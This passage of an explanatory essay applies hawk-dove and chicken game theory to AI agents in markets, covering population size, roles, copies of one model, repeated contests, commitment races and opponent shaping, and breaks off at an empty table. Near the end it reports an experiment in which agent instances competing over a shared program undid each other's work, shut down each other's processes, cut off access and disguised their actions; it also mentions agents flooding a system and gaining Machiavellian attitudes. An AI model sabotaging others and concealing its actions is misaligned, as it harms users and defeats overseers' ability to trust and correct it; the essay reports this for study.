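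How much a larger population protects the mixture depends on the payoffs. With V = 2, C = 10 and a base payoff of 5, Antal and Scheuring's formula implies that the time until one type disappears grows about tenfold for every 144 additional agents, apart from a factor of √N that changes much more slowly. With fifty agents, the mixture has little protection against chance. With a thousand, the exponential factor is about nine million. When a type disappears, it will almost always be the hawks, since they are the minority.

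A base payoff of 50 would weaken the protection against losing a type, because the contests would then make little difference to which agents get copied. This could describe a market in which users choose an agent mainly for its other features and hardly notice how it bargains. Making the expected time before a type is lost ten times longer would then take about 1,200 additional agents. Antal and Scheuring also found that if the equilibrium share is close to 0 or 1, a small population can lose a type even faster than it would if both types earned the same. The time grows exponentially with population size only in larger populations.

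Ficici and Pollack simulated the hawk-dove game with populations of 60 to 900 agents, running each size 100 times for 2,000 generations. Random draws weighted by payoff replaced the whole population each generation. The average share of hawks was slightly below the equilibrium of 58 per cent at every size, and it got closer as the population grew. Ficici and Pollack attribute the shortfall to populations taking longer to return to the equilibrium from below than from the same distance above. So a small, consistent deviation from V/C doesn't show that the theory has failed.

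For AI agents, N should count the agents that change independently. A market may contain 10,000 negotiating agents, but if they run on three models and each developer updates all its copies together, chance can remove a strategy about as easily as in a population of three. But developers keep releasing new agents, so a lost strategy can come back, which the Moran process rules out.

### When agents meet only their neighbours

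If agents play against and copy only their neighbours, the share of hawks can settle at a value other than V/C. In the prisoner's dilemma, such local interaction often helps cooperators, who survive in compact clusters where they mostly meet each other. Hauert and Doebeli reported in 2004 that in the snowdrift game it can instead leave fewer cooperators than random matching would. *Coveting thy neighbors fitness as a means to resolve social dilemmas* (2011) describes their explanation that the best move in the snowdrift game is the opposite of one's neighbour's, so cooperators form only thin, thread-like clusters, which offer little protection.

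Researchers still cite this result, for instance in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026), but it is not a general rule. An earlier study of the hawk-dove game by Killingback and Doebeli found that local interaction promotes cooperation. The two studies used different rules for copying neighbours, but this does not seem to explain the conflict. The review *Temporal and spatial effects beyond replicator dynamics* (2009) reports that, under both rules, local interaction helps cooperators when a hawk gains little from meeting a dove and hurts them when it gains a lot. Dividing a market into small regions could therefore make its agents either more or less aggressive.

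Agents may also be able to move. Yao, Xu and Cooney (2025), in *Pattern Formation in Agent-Based and PDE Models for Evolutionary Games*, simulated a row of 100 locations with V = 4 and C = 6, which makes two thirds of agents hawks at equilibrium. Agents played against everyone at their own location, multiplied when their payoffs were high and died off when it got crowded. When agents moved at random and hawks moved more than about fifty times as readily as doves, the population formed clumps. Both types then earned more on average and became more numerous.

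In other runs, agents preferred locations where their own type earned more. When doves responded to these differences much more strongly than hawks did, clumps formed again, but both types earned less. Helping cooperative agents find better markets therefore didn't make them better off in these simulations. This finding is tentative, because in a version of the model that uses equations instead of individual agents, the same kind of movement produced patterns too fine to be realistic. The benefit from fast-moving hawks also depends on the payoffs. According to the equations, random movement can produce clumps only if C is less than 2V, meaning more than half of the agents are hawks at equilibrium.

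### Costs that selection leaves out

In all of these models, the agents that fight bear the cost of fighting. But when two travel assistants overload a booking service by resending their requests, much of the cost falls on other customers, who have to wait. Users decide whether to keep an assistant based on what it does for them, so selection responds only to the part of C that those users bear.

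Suppose again that V is 2 and C is 10, but that the two users in a contest bear only 4 of the 10 and bystanders bear the other 6. Selection then works as though C were 4, and the equilibrium share of hawks is 50 per cent instead of 20. A quarter of contests are fights, up from 4 per cent, so the average loss per contest is 2.5, more than the prize. The two users together receive the prize of 2 and lose 1 on average, so each still gains 0.5. Bystanders lose 1.5 per contest.

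If users bear a fraction s of the cost C, and sC is greater than V, the equilibrium share of hawks is V/(sC) and the total loss per contest is V²/(s²C). Halving the fraction that users bear doubles the share of hawks and quadruples the loss. In this example, the total loss per contest exceeds the value of the prize once users bear less than about 45 per cent of the cost. Below 20 per cent, every agent is a hawk and the total loss per contest is 10.

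Agents behave the same way when they underestimate C, but selection tends to correct that mistake because agents that act on it lose money. Here the users have judged their own payoffs correctly, and with better data on those payoffs the population would only reach 50 per cent hawks sooner.

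## Roles, signals and copies of the same model

In the contests so far, the two agents were indistinguishable, but in practice they usually differ in some way. For example, one agent's request may reach the server first, or one may be buying and the other selling. If both agents can see such a difference, they can use it to decide who insists and who yields, even if it is unrelated to strength or to how much either agent wants the prize. A fixed division of roles then tends to replace the mix of aggressive and cooperative strategies.

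### Whoever came first insists

An agent can insist if it came first and yield if it came second. Biologists call this strategy "bourgeois" because it respects ownership. If every agent follows it, nobody fights. With a prize of V = 2 and a cost of conflict of C = 10, an agent that comes first half of the time averages 1.0 per contest, compared with 0.8 in the mixture. The table shows what a newcomer earns in such a population.

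| Newcomer's strategy | When it came first | When it came second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Always yield | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always insist | 2 | −4 | −1.0 |
| Follow the opposite rule | 1 | −4 | −1.5 |

Every other strategy earns less than the residents do, so the rule is an ESS without the tie-breaker. The opposite rule, under which latecomers insist, is an ESS for the same reason. If two companies released agents with opposite rules, the two kinds of agent would either fight or both back down whenever they met, and the more common rule would spread.

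Such a rule can invade the mixture. In a population with 20 per cent hawks, an agent that follows the rule earns 0.8 against residents, the same as they earn against each other, because residents ignore who came first. But two rule-followers earn 1.0 from each other, while residents average only 0.2 against a rule-follower. The rule's advantage is just 0.008 per contest when 1 per cent of agents follow it, but grows as it spreads. The mixture was stable against hawks, doves and randomisers, all of which ignore roles.

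*Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* describes Maynard Smith and Parker's 1976 work as the classic analysis of such contests. In 1980, the economist Reinhard Selten proved that if two opponents always hold different roles, no strategy that randomises in either role is evolutionarily stable.

To prove this, suppose the residents randomise when buying. Insisting and yielding must then earn buyers the same, or the better option would take over. Now add an agent that always insists when buying and otherwise behaves like a resident. It does as well against residents as they do against each other. When it buys from another newcomer, the seller behaves exactly as a resident would. The residents therefore do no better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other, so the second condition for an ESS fails. In the basic model, hawks limit their own numbers by fighting each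 other, but that limit is absent here because buyers never meet other buyers.

Both agents also have to read the cue the same way. Suppose each misjudges who came first in 10 per cent of contests, independently of the other. Both then insist in 9 per cent of contests, more than twice as often as in the mixture, and the average payoff is 0.55. Yet no agent gains by abandoning the rule on its own, because an agent that believes it came first faces an insisting opponent 18 per cent of the time, and insisting is the better choice below V/C, which is 20 per cent here. Agents can therefore keep following a rule that leaves them worse off than having no rule. In this example, the rule reduces fights only if each agent misjudges the order in less than about 4 per cent of contests, which could be hard to achieve when two booking requests arrive milliseconds apart.

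### Buyers and sellers as separate populations

If buyers' agents meet only sellers' agents, a buyer's best choice depends on s, the share of sellers that insist (hawks). With V = 2 and C = 10, insisting earns a buyer 1 − 5s more than yielding. The same holds for sellers, with s as the share of hawks among buyers. If 21 per cent of buyers and 19 per cent of sellers are hawks, insisting earns a buyer 0.05 more than yielding and a seller 0.05 less. The share of hawks therefore rises among buyers and falls among sellers, which makes both differences larger.

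Under the replicator equation, the gap between the two sides at first doubles about every 0.9 units of time. It keeps growing until all buyers insist and all sellers yield. Buyers then get 2 per contest and sellers get nothing. If the sellers had started with slightly more hawks, they would have ended up with the prize. A single model that serves both sides can split the same way if it can learn to insist when buying and yield when selling.

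In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) tested this on students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each of the eight sessions had 20 two-minute periods and usually twelve participants. Two hawks got 0 each, two doves got 9 each, and a hawk that met a dove got 15 while the dove got 3. These are the standard payoffs with V = 12 and C = 18, plus 3 points for everyone, so a single population should settle at two thirds hawks. Participants could switch strategy at any time and saw their payoff change immediately.

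In ten of the periods, each participant played against all the others. In the other ten, the software split the participants into two halves that played only against each other. The participants knew about both arrangements but weren't told which one was in use, and the display looked the same in both.

| At the end of a period | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in hawk share between the two halves | 23 points (predicted: 21) | 60 points (predicted: 100) |
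| Total earnings as a share of the maximum | 55% (predicted: 56%) | 77% (predicted: 100%) |

The prediction for one population isn't zero because the halves differ by chance. The overall hawk share in one population reached two thirds within seconds and stayed there. With two populations, the sides clearly moved apart but didn't split completely within two minutes. On average, one participant on the aggressive side was still yielding and one or two on the yielding side were still insisting. Hawks became more common on both sides before the split began, which Oprea and colleagues suggest may have been a short-lived vendetta.

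The side that ended one period ahead tended to stay ahead in the next. At the start of each period, the software gave everyone a random strategy, which sometimes put one side above two thirds hawks and the other below. If the side above had also ended the previous period ahead, it came out ahead again about 90 per cent of the time. If the other side had, the outcome was about even. In the theory, only the current shares of hawks matter, so it doesn't explain why the earlier period had an effect.

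Many markets lie somewhere between one population and two, because agents deal with their own side as well as the other. In the replicator equation, the mixture becomes unstable once more than half of an agent's opponents come from the other side. This result is less sharp when agents sometimes choose the worse option. In both the model and the data of *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk–dove game* (Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez, 2017), such noise reduces aggression when the setting is close to one population and makes the split between the two sides less extreme when it is close to two.

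Software agents can take on different roles even when their instructions are the same. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two neural networks to cross a 64-by-64 grid. Each agent received a reward for reaching the opposite edge, a large penalty for colliding with the other and a small penalty for every step. Although their starting positions were symmetric, one learned to go straight ahead while the other learned to step aside or wait. The agent that first happened to find the reward became the aggressive one.

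These two networks always faced each other, so each was in effect its own population. The theory predicts this result for separate populations, although Reddi and Vinnicombe do not report how many training runs ended this way. The result doesn't show what would happen if the agents kept changing partners.

### Agents that judge by a few trials

The split depends on how agents learn. *Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi and Heller, 2025) shows that when buyers and sellers judge each strategy by a few trials, aggressive and cooperative strategies can both persist in each group.

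Their example is the sale of a house. Two flexible parties agree on a fair price and get 1 each. A stubborn party that meets a flexible one gets 1 + g, leaving the other with 1 − g. Two stubborn parties will probably fail to agree, so they get 0. Stubbornness is the better strategy when the share of stubborn opponents is below g, so the share of hawks at the mixed equilibrium is g. This g corresponds to V/C, which is 0.2 in the running example of V = 2 and C = 10. If one side of the market were always stubborn and the other always flexible, every sale would go through and the stubborn side would always get the better price. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, the working paper behind the 2025 article, points out that real house sales often fail and usually divide the gains more evenly.

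In the model, a new agent tries each strategy k times, against a new opponent each time, and keeps the one with the higher average payoff. When k is two, the market splits if g is below a third. If g is above a third, both sides stay mixed whatever the initial shares, unless the split is already complete, but the hawk share no longer equals g. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* puts it at 42 per cent when g is between a third and a half, and at 58 per cent for any higher g. Raising g from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore has no effect on the hawk share, which would rise by 30 percentage points if it equalled g.

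With g = 0.2, the market can stay mixed if sample sizes vary. Suppose that half of new agents try each strategy once, the other half try each five times, and the market starts from a nearly complete split, where all but a small fraction ε of buyers insist and all but the same fraction of sellers yield. If a new seller tries each strategy once, there is a probability ε that it meets a yielding buyer when it insists, and it then wrongly concludes that insisting is better. A new buyer who insists five times has a probability of about 5ε of meeting an insisting seller. With that one failure, the buyer's total from insisting is 4 × 1.2 = 4.8, less than the 5 it got from yielding five times.

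About 0.5ε of new sellers choose to insist and 3ε of new buyers choose to yield. The split breaks down if the product of the two coefficients is greater than 1, and here it is 1.5, so each side's misleading experiences keep producing exceptions on the other side. With larger samples, a single surprise doesn't change an agent's choice, and the split survives once established.

Agents are more likely to split if they already know the payoffs and see what a few opponents did. If they all observe the same number of opponents, and that number is at least two, they split from nearly every starting point. When agents compared payoffs, roughly half of the 270 combinations of g and sample sizes tested numerically led to a mixture.

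The laboratory result doesn't contradict this, because participants in that experiment saw the average behaviour of all their opponents. The working paper proposes a version in which people see only their own opponent, and predicts that both sides will stay mixed if g is high enough. Among AI agents, the amount of data may therefore matter as much as the payoffs. A developer that learns from a million logged negotiations would push a market towards a split. Users who try a tough agent and an easygoing one twice each could keep it mixed.

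### A coin that assigns roles

Agents with no existing difference between them can use a coin toss to decide who takes which role. In 1974, the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced what is now called correlated equilibrium, in which a signal assigns each player an action and nobody gains by disobeying it as long as the others obey.

Suppose a marketplace tosses a fair coin before each contest and tells one agent to insist and the other to yield. With V = 2 and C = 10, the agent told to insist gets 2, but would get 1 if it yielded. The agent told to yield gets 0, but would average −4 if it insisted. Neither gains by disobeying. Each agent averages 1.0 instead of the mixture's 0.8, because the coin prevents the fights that occur in 4 per cent of contests under the mixture. In general, the coin raises the average payoff by V²/(2C).

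The first-come rule gives the same average, but the coin shares the prizes equally over time. Under the first-come rule, an agent with a faster connection would win nearly every contest, and in a market that has split, the yielding side never gets the prize. The coin also saves any time two doves would have spent haggling. If haggling lowers each dove's payoff by t, a population of doves averages 1 − t, while agents that obey the coin still average 1.0.

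The coin makes half of all actions aggressive but causes no fights, so the number of fights depends on which agents insist at the same time as well as on how many insist.

### Copies without a cue

Two copies of one model tend to make the same choice instead of different ones. Suppose that agents insist 20 per cent of the time, as the formula predicts. If they choose independently, 4 per cent of contests are fights. If some detail that both copies see, such as the wording of the listing, always leads them to the same choice, 20 per cent of contests are fights. The average payoff falls from 0.8 to 0, even though the agents insist just as often.

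Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several cases of conformity among AI agents. In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started building a computer game together at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with exactly the same name. In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic expects less conformity in real use, where agents have different backgrounds and run on different companies' models, but still more than among people.

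Choosing alike gives copies of a model an advantage over strangers when two agents must pick the same meeting place, but harms them when they must pick different ones. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark by researchers at McGill University, tested 13 language models on both kinds of game. Two copies of a model each made one choice, without communicating, after learning that the other player was the same model. A score of 1 means that they reached the best joint outcome, −1 means the worst, and 0 means that they did as well together as in the worst equilibrium in which both use the same strategy.

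In anti-coordination games, where players gain by choosing differently, several of the smaller, openly available models scored below −0.5. In chicken, the eleven models in this group scored between −0.21 and 0.76, mostly near zero. Google's Gemma 3 12B had the highest score in chicken but was among the models below −0.5 in anti-coordination. A tendency to choose alike could explain both results, because two copies that both yield in chicken do well by sharing the prize, while two copies that pick the same action in an anti-coordination game do badly.

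The two large commercial models did much better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in both kinds of game, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1.00 in five of the seven kinds tested. In anti-coordination games, two copies that choose with the same probabilities can do no better than roughly the mixed equilibrium, a score of about 0, so the high-scoring copies must have found some difference to use. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the agents had no player number to break the tie, but they also describe querying the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the models could see these labels, the high scores may show skill at turning a label into a role rather than at coordinating without a label.

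A high score in chicken doesn't show that the behaviour is stable either. Two copies that always yield reach the best joint outcome in the hawk-dove game, but hawks could still invade a population of them. The benchmark tested each model only against itself.

### Meeting one's own type

Copies can also affect the mixture by changing who meets whom. If a company's agents all bargain the same way and its customers mostly deal with each other, hawks meet hawks and doves meet doves more often than they would by chance. Biologists have studied the same effect in animals that compete with relatives, which are more likely than strangers to share their strategy. In 1979, Alan Grafen published an analysis of the hawk-dove game between relatives.

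Suppose that an agent meets its own type with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. This extra probability r is the assortment. A hawk's average payoff is then

r(V − C)/2 + (1 − r)[p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V],

and a dove's is

rV/2 + (1 − r)(1 − p)V/2.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the hawk's advantage, [(1 − r)(V − Cp) − rC]/2. It is zero when

p* = V/C − r/(1 − r).

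With V/C = 0.2, an r of 0.1 reduces the equilibrium share of hawks from 20 to about 9 per cent and raises the average payoff from 0.8 to 0.92. If r is 1/6, r/(1 − r) equals V/C, so no hawks remain and the average payoff rises to 1.0. In general, hawks disappear once r reaches V/(V + C). Assortment can also preserve some doves when C is less than V, where random matching would leave only hawks.

"Own type" here means agents with the same strategy, whether or not they run on the same model. If users give their own instructions, one copy of a model can play hawk and another dove, and a meeting between them does not raise r. Models from different companies are the same type if they both play hawk.

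Assortment works without any agent knowing about it. Hawks earn less because they meet other hawks more often, and selection then makes them rarer. An agent might also reason that its copy thinks exactly as it does and will therefore make the same choice. Such an agent compares only the outcomes in which both do the same thing. It expects −4 if it insists and 1 if it yields, so it yields, even in its first contest and without any selection. In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

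There is little evidence that language models reliably reason this way. The McGill researchers told every model that it was playing against a copy of itself and describe no runs without this information, so it's unclear how much it contributed to the scores. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas that Anthropic ran, the agents could talk to each other and all settled on the same strategy, but they all defected at the same time and lost much of their reward.

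Assortment protects yielding agents because hawks keep meeting other hawks and do badly. An agent that yields because it believes it faces a copy lacks this protection, so any hawk that passes for a copy gets the whole prize.

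## Repeated contests, commitment and escalation

When the same agents expect to meet again, each can base its behaviour on what the other did last time. This can nearly eliminate fighting or make it more common, depending on how the agents use that memory.

### Tit-for-tat among hawks and doves

*Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games* (Ramazi and Cao, 2019) studies a population with four strategies: hawk, dove, tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat plays dove the first time it meets an opponent, then copies that opponent's previous move. Suspicious tit-for-tat does the same but starts with hawk.

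Suppose that two agents who have just had a contest meet again with a probability of 75 per cent, so that a pair has four contests on average. With V = 2 and C = 10, the agent in each row can expect these totals over all its contests with one opponent:

| | Against a dove | Against tit-for-tat | Against suspicious tit-for-tat | Against a hawk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 4 | 4 | 3.4 | −12 |
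| **Suspicious tit-for-tat** | 5 | 4.6 | −16 | −16 |
| **Hawk** | 8 | −10 | −16 | −16 |

A hawk that meets tit-for-tat takes the prize in the first contest and then has to fight in every later one, for a total of 2 − 12 = −10. Two tit-for-tat agents get 4 each, so a lone hawk can't invade a population of them. Tit-for-tat resists invasion in this way whenever the chance of meeting again exceeds V/(V + C), which is one in six here. Assortment has to reach the same value to eliminate hawks.

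However, tit-for-tat can't invade the original mixture either. With 20 per cent hawks, residents average 3.2 over four contests. A lone tit-for-tat agent averages only 0.8, because it gets 4 from each dove but loses 12 against each hawk by retaliating against an opponent that never changes its behaviour.

If tit-for-tat becomes common, it can keep hawks out. In a population of doves and tit-for-tat agents, hawks do worse than the residents as long as more than 22 per cent of agents play tit-for-tat. But without hawks, doves and tit-for-tat agents behave identically, so the tit-for-tat share can drift below 22 per cent and let hawks back in. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) reports similar erosion in a simplified prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation typically ended because reciprocating agents had drifted into being too lenient.

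Suspicious tit-for-tat prevents this drift. When nearly everyone plays tit-for-tat, suspicious agents earn more than the rest, but they fight each other in every contest, so their share settles at about 3 per cent. Tit-for-tat earns more against them than doves do (3.4 instead of 3), so doves no longer replace it. This second mixture, with 97 per cent tit-for-tat, resists both hawks and doves, and its average payoff is almost 1.0 per contest.

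The same payoffs therefore allow two stable mixtures, and which one the population reaches depends on the starting shares. Ramazi and Cao prove that with these four strategies the population always settles at an equilibrium instead of cycling. They also find that adding the two copying strategies increases the share of cooperative agents.

Memory can also help an agent exploit doves. An "opportunist" shares at first and then does the opposite of its opponent's last move, so it attacks doves and yields to hawks. In the original mixture, it gets 7 from each dove and nothing from hawks, for an average of 5.6, so it spreads quickly. Two opportunists do badly against each other because they alternate between sharing and fighting. The population settles at about 49 per cent doves, 24 per cent hawks and 27 per cent opportunists, and the average payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.56 per contest. The 97 per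 cent tit-for-tat population avoids this problem because an opportunist gets only about 0.4 in total from a tit-for-tat agent.

### Taking turns

Two agents that meet repeatedly can also take turns getting the whole prize. In the basic model, each agent then averages V/2 per contest, the same as from sharing. Like using a coin to assign roles, taking turns avoids haggling.

Nowak simulated populations whose members could use any strategy based on the last one or two rounds of an endlessly repeated game. In populations of 1,000, with one agent in a hundred trying a random new strategy at each update, agents using two-round strategies reached the highest possible payoff in all 289 games he tested. They came to share in games where sharing gave the higher payoff, and to take turns where alternating did. Populations of 100 often reached lower payoffs.

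In snowdrift games, strategies that remembered only one round often got stuck in what Nowak calls the "Hold-trap", where one agent keeps insisting and the other keeps yielding for long stretches, and the population fails to settle into regular turn-taking. The trap appears only if yielding to a hawk gives a higher payoff than sharing with a dove. In the hawk-dove game, this requires haggling to reduce each dove's payoff by more than half the prize.

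### How language models respond to aggression

Language models differ widely in how they retaliate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 repeated games. In the cooperation games, which include several versions of the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after its opponent defected, a pattern much like tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in either case. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22 per cent) than after cooperation (14 per cent), so an opponent could profit by defecting.

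These figures don't show whether the models would retaliate in chicken. Defecting against a defector in a prisoner's dilemma doesn't require accepting a lower payoff, even in a single round, whereas retaliating in chicken means risking a crash. Affonso included two versions of chicken but combines them with two communication games in a risk-taking index. Twenty of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on it. If these models swerve as often as their scores suggest, a more aggressive agent would do very well against them.

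The models' behaviour in the last round may not carry over to chicken either. All the models knew how many rounds they would play. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine of the cooperation games and never in round ten, when nobody could punish it afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, a known last round can undermine cooperation from the start, because both players expect defection at the end whatever they do before it. Chicken is different because its last contest has more than one equilibrium. Two agents could agree to share the first prize and toss a coin for each of the next two, unless one of them attacks in the first contest, in which case it must yield in the other two. If each prize is worth V = 2, attacking gains 1 and then loses 2 on average. The attacker would still have reason to yield in the last contest, because yielding is the best reply to an opponent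 that attacks.

The contests may also change the agents. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, had groups of three agents chat and then play five rounds of chicken, the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt. The agents answered personality questionnaires before and after. After playing with similar agents, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with Machiavellian statements 6 percentage points more often, which was not a significant change. The increase was 36 points when one of the other two agents had instructions to win by any means. With gpt-oss-120b, most measures of willingness to cooperate increased instead. These results combine all three games and measure attitudes instead of moves, so agents that express more ruthless attitudes afterwards might still swerve just as often in chicken.

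### A reputation for stubbornness

If agents can look up how an opponent treated others, they can respond to its record the first time they meet it. Yielding is the best reply to an agent that always insists, so an agent benefits from a reputation for stubbornness.

In the mixture with 20 per cent hawks, an agent averages 0.8 per contest. If every opponent yields because it knows the agent always insists, the agent gets 2. To earn this reputation, the agent may have to fight another hawk instead of backing down, and it loses 4 on average in such a fight. With the extra 1.2 per contest, it recovers the loss from one fight within four contests, or within seven if only half of its opponents check its record.

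In 1982, the economists Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, showed that an agent that would rather not fight can gain by fighting in early contests if its opponents think there is even a small chance that it always fights. This is because backing down once would reveal that it doesn't. The incentive to fight fades as the last contest approaches.

A reputation for stubbornness helps an agent only if others yield to it. When two agents with this reputation meet, each expects the other to give way, and neither wants to damage its record by yielding. Reputation can therefore make fights between known hawks and other agents rarer, while making fights between two known hawks harder to stop.

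A reputation for retaliation has a similar advantage and fewer drawbacks. A hawk that can recognize a tit-for-tat opponent and adjust to it does better by sharing from the start than by fighting later. The tit-for-tat agent then avoids the losses that kept it from invading the original mixture.

An AI agent's reputation might belong to the product instead of the individual agent. A company whose shopping agent negotiates 10,000 times a day could recover the cost of a few failed deals within hours if sellers learned that the agent never raises its offer. But an agent can only have a reputation if others can identify it. Anthropic notes that today's agents enter markets with no reputation to lose, and an agent known for backing down could return under a new name.

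### Committing first

Even in a single contest, an agent can get the benefit of a reputation for stubbornness by visibly making itself unable to yield. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain power by giving up options. In one of his examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

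In the running example, an agent facing a committed opponent gets 0 if it yields and −4 on average if it insists, so it yields and the committed agent gets 2. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, they fight and average −4 each.

The strategist Herman Kahn described the same problem in the game of chicken. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver is watching. If the other driver isn't watching, or has just thrown out his own wheel, they crash.

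The option to commit effectively creates another hawk-dove game one step earlier. Suppose each agent either commits or waits, and two agents that wait play the original game and average 0.8. An agent that commits gets 2 against one that waits and −4 against another that commits. The general formula gives an equilibrium in which 23 per cent commit and everyone averages 0.62, less than the 0.8 they would average if nobody could commit.

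In this game, both agents decide at the same moment. An agent that can act earlier wins, so each has a reason to move before the other. In a 2019 essay, *The Commitment Races Problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this could push agents to commit before they have thought carefully about the consequences or learned what their opponents want. He was also concerned about agents that predict each other. If an agent yields to a commitment it merely expects, its opponent can "move first" without acting earlier, and thinking hard about an opponent can become a disadvantage.

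The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has replied that such races happen only if agents reward whoever commits first. An agent can instead refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. In the running example, it would yield to a committed opponent slightly less than 5/6 of the time. The opponent would then expect slightly less than 2 × 5/6 − 4 × 1/6 = 1, the payoff from sharing.

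This policy deters opponents that foresee it. Against an opponent that has already committed, the refusals lose about 0.67 per contest compared with always yielding, for the same reason that tit-for-tat loses against fixed hawks. The policy also depends on what each side considers fair. If a buyer thinks the fair price is $850 and a seller thinks it is $950, each may refuse the other's offer on principle.

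Another reply is to make commitments conditional. An agent could commit to insisting unless its opponent has made the same conditional commitment, in which case they toss a coin. This suits software because two programs can in principle read each other's code, whereas people have to guess at each other's intentions. Two agents with this rule never fight each other, but each must still decide how to respond to an opponent that has committed unconditionally. If the agent yields, the opponent gains from its commitment, and if the agent insists, they fight.

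A commitment works only if opponents believe it. A shopping agent can claim that its user has forbidden it to pay more than $850 whether or not this is true, so a seller has little reason to trust the claim. A spending limit that a payment provider enforces and confirms to the seller would be more convincing.

### An agent that learns more slowly than its opponent

Learning agents can commit without announcing it if one holds its position while the other adapts. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) demonstrated this in repeated chicken. The researchers trained pairs of agents based on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, for 20 rounds at a time.

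Two ordinary learners, each updating after every 20 rounds, averaged 2.00 per round each across ten training runs. In each run, one learned to go straight and the other to swerve, as in the split between two populations. Garcia Segura and colleagues then replaced one of the learners with a "shaper", which updated only after every 100 rounds and aimed to maximise its total reward over those rounds. Early in training, the shaper began to swerve much less often, and the ordinary learner adapted by swerving. The shaper ended up with 2.98 per round and its opponent with 1.01.

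The results were nearly the same when the opponent initially swerved 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. An ordinary learner given a summary of past play did not produce the effect. The opponent faced a fixed shaper policy through several of its own updates, so its best response was to learn to swerve.

This suggests that in a market where agents keep learning from their negotiations, the agent that adapts most readily may end up yielding. The evidence is from a single small model that could only output a move, so it's unclear whether larger models that can talk would be as easy to exploit. Two shapers would also pose a problem for each other, because each would wait for the other to adapt.

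### The war of attrition

In the hawk-dove game, the loss from a fight is fixed. Often, though, two agents can keep fighting for as long as they like, and their losses grow until one gives up. Maynard Smith modelled this in 1974 as a war of attrition. Each agent chooses how long to hold out, and the one that holds out longer gets the prize V. Both agents' losses depend on how long the contest lasts before the first one quits.

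No fixed quitting time can be stable in a contest won by whoever waits longest. If everyone quits after one minute, an agent that waits slightly longer wins every contest. If everyone holds out so long that they lose more than they gain, an agent that quits immediately does better. Quitting times in a stable population must therefore be unpredictable, and Bishop and Cannings worked out their distribution in 1978.

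Suppose two agents are contesting a prize worth V, and each loses 1 unit of payoff per minute of waiting. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile only if the opponent might quit in that time. If an opponent that is still holding out quits at a rate of λ per minute, an agent that waits gains λV per minute on average and loses 1. The gain and loss balance when λ = 1/V. Since this rate doesn't depend on how long the contest has lasted, the agents' persistence times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of V.

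A contest ends as soon as either agent quits, which happens at a rate of 2/V, so it lasts V/2 minutes on average. On average, each agent loses V/2 by waiting, and their combined losses equal the full value of the prize. The hawk-dove game is this wasteful only in its worst case, when C equals V.

With V = 2, agents are prepared to wait two minutes on average, and the average contest lasts one minute. The two agents together lose more by waiting than the prize is worth in 37 per cent of contests, and the winner alone does in 14 per cent.

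An agent that has already used a lot of resources has exactly as much reason to continue as it had at the start, because it can't recover them either way and its opponent is no closer to quitting. It also has to keep its quitting time secret, because an opponent that learns the agent will quit after three minutes can win by waiting slightly longer.

A deadline helps only if it is short. Suppose a marketplace ends any contest after m minutes and tosses a coin for the prize. If m is below V/2, every agent holds out until the deadline, but together they spend less than the prize is worth. If m is above V/2, some agents quit early and others wait for the coin toss, and their combined spending on average equals the prize's value, as it does without a deadline.

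The waste disappears if one agent is known to be willing to wait longer than V minutes, because the other then quits immediately. A commitment or a role cue, such as who came first, can achieve this. Without either, having more at stake can be a disadvantage. For example, if a buyer values the prize at 4, a seller values it at 2, and both know this, then in one equilibrium the seller wins two thirds of the time. The seller has to be less likely to quit at any moment, or the buyer, who has more to gain, would never give up. This equilibrium is unlikely to last, because buyers and sellers can tell each other apart, and Selten's result rules out stable randomising in that case.

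### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic observed a contest of this kind among its own models in an experiment published in August 2026. In each episode, it gave three instances of the same model four hours to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared machine. Each instance had to move the program to a different programming language, so at most one could succeed. None initially knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

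Every model that Anthropic tested quickly concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing its work. The agents undid each other's changes, shut down each other's programs, cut off each other's access and disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four classes:

| Outcome | What happened | Closest equivalent in the models |
|---|---|---|
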